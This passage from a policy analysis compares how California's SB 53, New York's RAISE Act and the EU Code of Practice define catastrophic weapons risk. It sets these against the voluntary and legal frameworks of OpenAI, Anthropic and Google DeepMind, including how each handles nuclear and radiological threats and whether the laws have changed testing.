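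Anthropic has faced this problem in other areas. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the tests for automated research and that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Expert opinion is evidence, but a small group may share blind spots, and employees have an interest in their company's releases. Gathering it also takes time, which is scarce when a company releases a new model every month or two.

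The AI news site gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement make companies more likely to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold. If a company declares a threshold crossed only when it has positive evidence, and no test can provide that evidence, it will treat the model as below the threshold by default.

Whether this happens depends on who carries the burden of proof. Under the rule that put Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic had to show that a model was well below a threshold, so a saturated test counted in favour of caution. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has asked for "analysis and arguments making a strong case for safety", and says it can't specify in advance which tests will be decisive. That is honest about the state of the science, but it makes a doubtful case easier to decide in the company's favour. A "much less clear" judgement about Mythos 5 probably would not have satisfied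 the older rule.

As gentic.news notes, Anthropic introduced protective measures for novel weapons with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 even though it had concluded that the threshold was not crossed. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gave the danger of misuse in biology as one reason for restricting access to its Mythos models. But a company can relax protections it adds by choice more easily than ones its policy requires. Anthropic's conclusion about the threshold also affects how it secures its models' weights. Mowshowitz criticises the company for still protecting them only to the ASL-3 standard, which does not cover theft by nation states.

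To correct the bias, gentic.news proposes intermediate warning levels that a company could reach on weaker evidence. OpenAI had such a level in 2023, when it rated a model High for helping with even a weak new threat. Anthropic could set one at the point where teams of recent PhDs with a model match teams of specialists in a controlled study. It could decide beforehand which protections would follow, and adopt them without waiting for proof that a model can replace one of the world's leading experts.

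## What changes when laws name all four weapon classes?

The main laws and codes on frontier AI, from California, New York and the European Union, cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas a company can leave any of these out of its voluntary framework. The two states also set a far lower threshold of harm than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Both companies have responded with separate legal documents that cover all four classes. The laws have made them describe how they handle nuclear and radiological risk, but there is little public sign that the laws have led to more testing.

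### The legal definitions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which includes all three companies. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Act in a database of AI policies, contains the definition of "catastrophic risk". For weapons, it has three parts:

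1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. The model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.
3. The model would do so by giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a weapon from any of the four classes.

All three parts of the Act's definition have to apply, so expert help with a weapon that could hurt only ten people and do little damage is not a catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* wrongly lists the casualties and the weapons help as alternatives.

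"Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, not the person who receives it. The definition doesn't mention novices, state programmes or an attacker's resources, so it can cover help given to a trained biologist working on a known weapon, a case that OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds leave out.

The Act doesn't define "expert-level", but the term most naturally means help as good as an expert would give. Some models may already be close to that. Two of the three chemistry specialists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist.

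The Act excludes information that people can find in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This resembles Google's baseline of a world without generative AI. The exclusion matters most for radiological weapons, because so much of the literature is open. A developer could argue that its model only repeats textbooks, but in the study by Gupta and colleagues, people with the model wrote better radiological plans than people with a search engine, so the model helped them beyond what they could look up. The Act leaves open whether a plan tailored to one user counts as publicly accessible information.

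New York's RAISE Act originally set a standard of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* reports that the governor signed a replacement text on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now defines catastrophic risk as California's law does, but adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

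The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers companies one voluntary way to meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the Code must always assess four risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The Code sets no numerical threshold for harm. OpenAI, which follows the Code, describes the weapons risk as enabling attacks "or accidents", for example by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or increasing their potential impact. That description covers every stage from design to use, including acquisition. Help with stealing a radioactive source would easily fit it, but California's wording would cover such help only if it counted as help with creating or releasing a weapon.

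| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon classes | All four | All four | All four |
| Help that counts | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a weapon | Same as California | Significantly lowering barriers or increasing impact |
| Harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same as California | No number |
| What the company publishes | A framework, and summaries of its risk assessments with each new model | Same, but the framework must describe its methods "in detail" | Summaries where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
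| What the authorities receive | Incident reports within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours, and the same summaries | The unredacted framework within five business days |

The two state laws set a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" begins at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, the states' thresholds are 40 times lower for casualties and 200 times lower for economic damage. An attack like the one in Tokyo could well meet California's threshold, which includes serious injuries.

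### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. The document is both the framework that California requires and a public summary of the one OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. OpenAI says its voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

In the legal document, OpenAI gives more than 50 "fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage or losses as examples of severe harm. It doesn't mention serious injuries, although California counts them. This could matter for chemical attacks, which often injure many more people than they kill. But because the figures are only examples, OpenAI's definition is broad enough to include injuries.

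The document has a single category for all four weapon classes, with three tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do | Weapon classes named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offer little more than a search engine does, or give experts minor help | None |
| 2 | Enable people with a basic relevant background to create known threats | Biological and chemical |
| 3 | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human intervention | Biological |

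Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds of OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework almost word for word. The first half of Tier 3 could in theory include a new kind of radiological or nuclear threat, but OpenAI's only example is a biological agent. OpenAI leaves nuclear and radiological weapons to further research, as it does in the Preparedness Framework.

The category is therefore much broader than the tiers inside it. A model that gave a beginner excellent help with a dirty bomb would not reach Tier 2, because the weapon is neither biological nor chemical, or Tier 3, because the weapon is a familiar kind. Yet California's definition describes this kind of help, provided the attack could do enough damage.

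OpenAI and California also treat help to experts differently. OpenAI puts a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in its lowest tier, Tier 1, but California's definition may still cover the model if its help is as good as a specialist's and could lead to more than 50 deaths.

OpenAI has one general rule that could fill these gaps. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds protections that sufficiently reduce the risk. As written, the rule applies to all four weapon classes. But OpenAI decides whether a risk is acceptable partly by reviewing the tiers, which don't describe any dangerous radiological or nuclear capability that its staff could compare a model with.

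### Anthropic's two documents and Google's one

Anthropic separates its legal and voluntary documents even more sharply. In a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without adopting any law's definition. It deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks.

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a plan. The framework covers threats from all four weapon classes, along with cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic uses a tiered system to evaluate its models' capabilities in these areas, but did not explain in its announcement whether nuclear and radiological weapons have their own tiers.

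Two months later, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the thresholds in its voluntary policy. Its public commitments on these weapons now depend largely on the compliance framework. That framework therefore goes further here than the voluntary policy, although Anthropic describes the voluntary policy as reflecting best practice even where that goes beyond the law.

In its December announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Under the Act, a large developer that materially changes its legal framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But Anthropic had already made the compliance framework its legal document, so this requirement didn't apply when it narrowed its voluntary policy in February 2026.

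Google DeepMind seems to use one document for both purposes. Google does not present the Frontier Safety Framework as a response to any particular law, but much of the framework's language matches the EU Code's, including "post-market monitoring" and the steps for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Google also titled its October report on Gemini 4 Argon a "Safety & Security Report", which is almost the same name as the EU uses for the reports companies prepare on each model. Google may still send regulators other documents.

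Using one document has an advantage for nuclear and radiological weapons. If the Frontier Safety Framework is Google's legal framework in California, Google has to comply with it and could not drop a weapon class from the text without publishing a reason. But this duty would not cover the unpublished reference scenarios behind the text.

Google's lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, also fits the state laws better than its critical level does. An attack that killed 60 people might well count as "significant but not severe", and it would exceed the death toll set in California's law. Google added the tracked level in April 2026, after that law took effect, but doesn't give the law as a reason.

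### A dirty bomb that costs $10 billion

Suppose an AI model helps someone with basic technical training contaminate a business district with radioactive material. Three people die and 20 are seriously injured. The authorities close several blocks and demolish some buildings, and property losses total $10 billion.

| Document | Level for people | Level for damage | Does the attack reach either level? |
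|---|---|---|---|
| California's Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Yes, ten times the damage level |
| OpenAI's legal document | More than 50 dead | More than $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes, ten times the damage level |
| OpenAI's voluntary framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No, about 5 percent of the damage level |

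The 5 percent figure is again calculated from $200 billion, taken as the start of "hundreds of billions". The type of damage also matters. If only $600 million of the loss were property damage and the rest were lost trade, the attack might fall below California's threshold. The result under OpenAI's voluntary framework would not change, because it counts all economic damage.

California's law requires more than large-scale damage for this to be a catastrophic risk. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the model must give expert-level help that goes beyond repeating public information. If the model only gave the attacker information found in any physics textbook, its developer could rely on the exclusion for public information.

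Suppose instead that pre-release tests show that the model gives beginners expert-level help with such attacks. OpenAI would then have good reason to treat the risk as catastrophic under its legal document. It would have to consider whether its protections reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and its general rule would bar deployment if they did not. If it publicly described the radiological risk as negligible, it would risk a penalty for a misleading statement. If it had run the tests under its legal framework, it would also have to summarise the assessment when it released the model.

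OpenAI's voluntary framework would add little. The possible damage is too small to count as severe harm, and the framework sets no threshold for radiological weapons that could trigger the High safeguards. OpenAI might still strengthen its protections, but it would have to choose them case by case.

The larger problem is that this example assumes OpenAI ran a radiological test, which California's law doesn't require and neither of OpenAI's frameworks commits it to. Without a test, OpenAI might not learn about the capability until someone used it. An attack like this one would then probably count as a critical safety incident. OpenAI would have to report it to California within 15 days of discovering it, and New York will require a report within 72 hours.

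### Testing or only describing?

California's law requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developers choose the thresholds and the tests. The State Assembly's analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess the risks. When a company releases a model, it summarises the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so a company whose framework includes no nuclear test has no nuclear result to report.

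*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the Act for holding companies only to their own commitments, with no systematic way to check that they keep them. The commitments have some legal force, because a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum penalty in California at $1 million per violation, which is one ten-thousandth of the damage in the example above. In New York the maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

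These penalties may discourage specific promises. A company that commits to a radiological test for every new model violates its framework if it misses one, but it is hardly ever possible to show that a company broke a promise to "continue to research" radiological threats. OpenAI's commitment is of the second kind, although it used similar language in its voluntary framework before California passed the law.

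The EU Code comes closer to requiring tests. Companies must develop scenarios for each risk they identify, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They must also complete a full assessment before putting a model on the EU market. But the Code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as one risk, so a company could argue that good biological tests are enough, especially since the Code allows it to match the depth of its assessment to the size of the risk.

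That argument is weak for radiological weapons, because a study of how well a model explains virology provides very little evidence about dirty bombs. The Code also calls for precaution where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. OpenAI argues that nuclear weapons are hard to study outside a classified setting, but under the Code that difficulty would be a reason for more care. The EU's AI Office, which oversees these duties, could settle the matter by expecting at least one scenario for each weapon class.

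Published results suggest that the laws have not changed testing much so far. The capability levels in OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra, and the labels in Anthropic's 2026 cards, still leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, although California's law was already in force. Google reports on all four classes, as it did before the law.

The companies may have run tests they didn't publish. California lets them remove information to protect public safety or national security, which could easily apply to nuclear results. But they then have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A company that had tested its model with the Department of Energy could therefore often disclose the test without revealing the result.

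The laws have had more effect on what companies write than on what they do. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. This is partly because legislators chose modest rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the state bills that became law were those that mirrored what the industry already did.

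Legislators could create a duty to test for every listed weapon class by requiring a separate finding for each, even if the finding were only that the company had no adequate test. California's next review is unlikely to lead to this, because it concerns only the definitions that determine which models and developers the Act covers. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update those definitions by 1 January 2027. New York's new AI office could propose separate findings, because from 2028 it has to publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the law.
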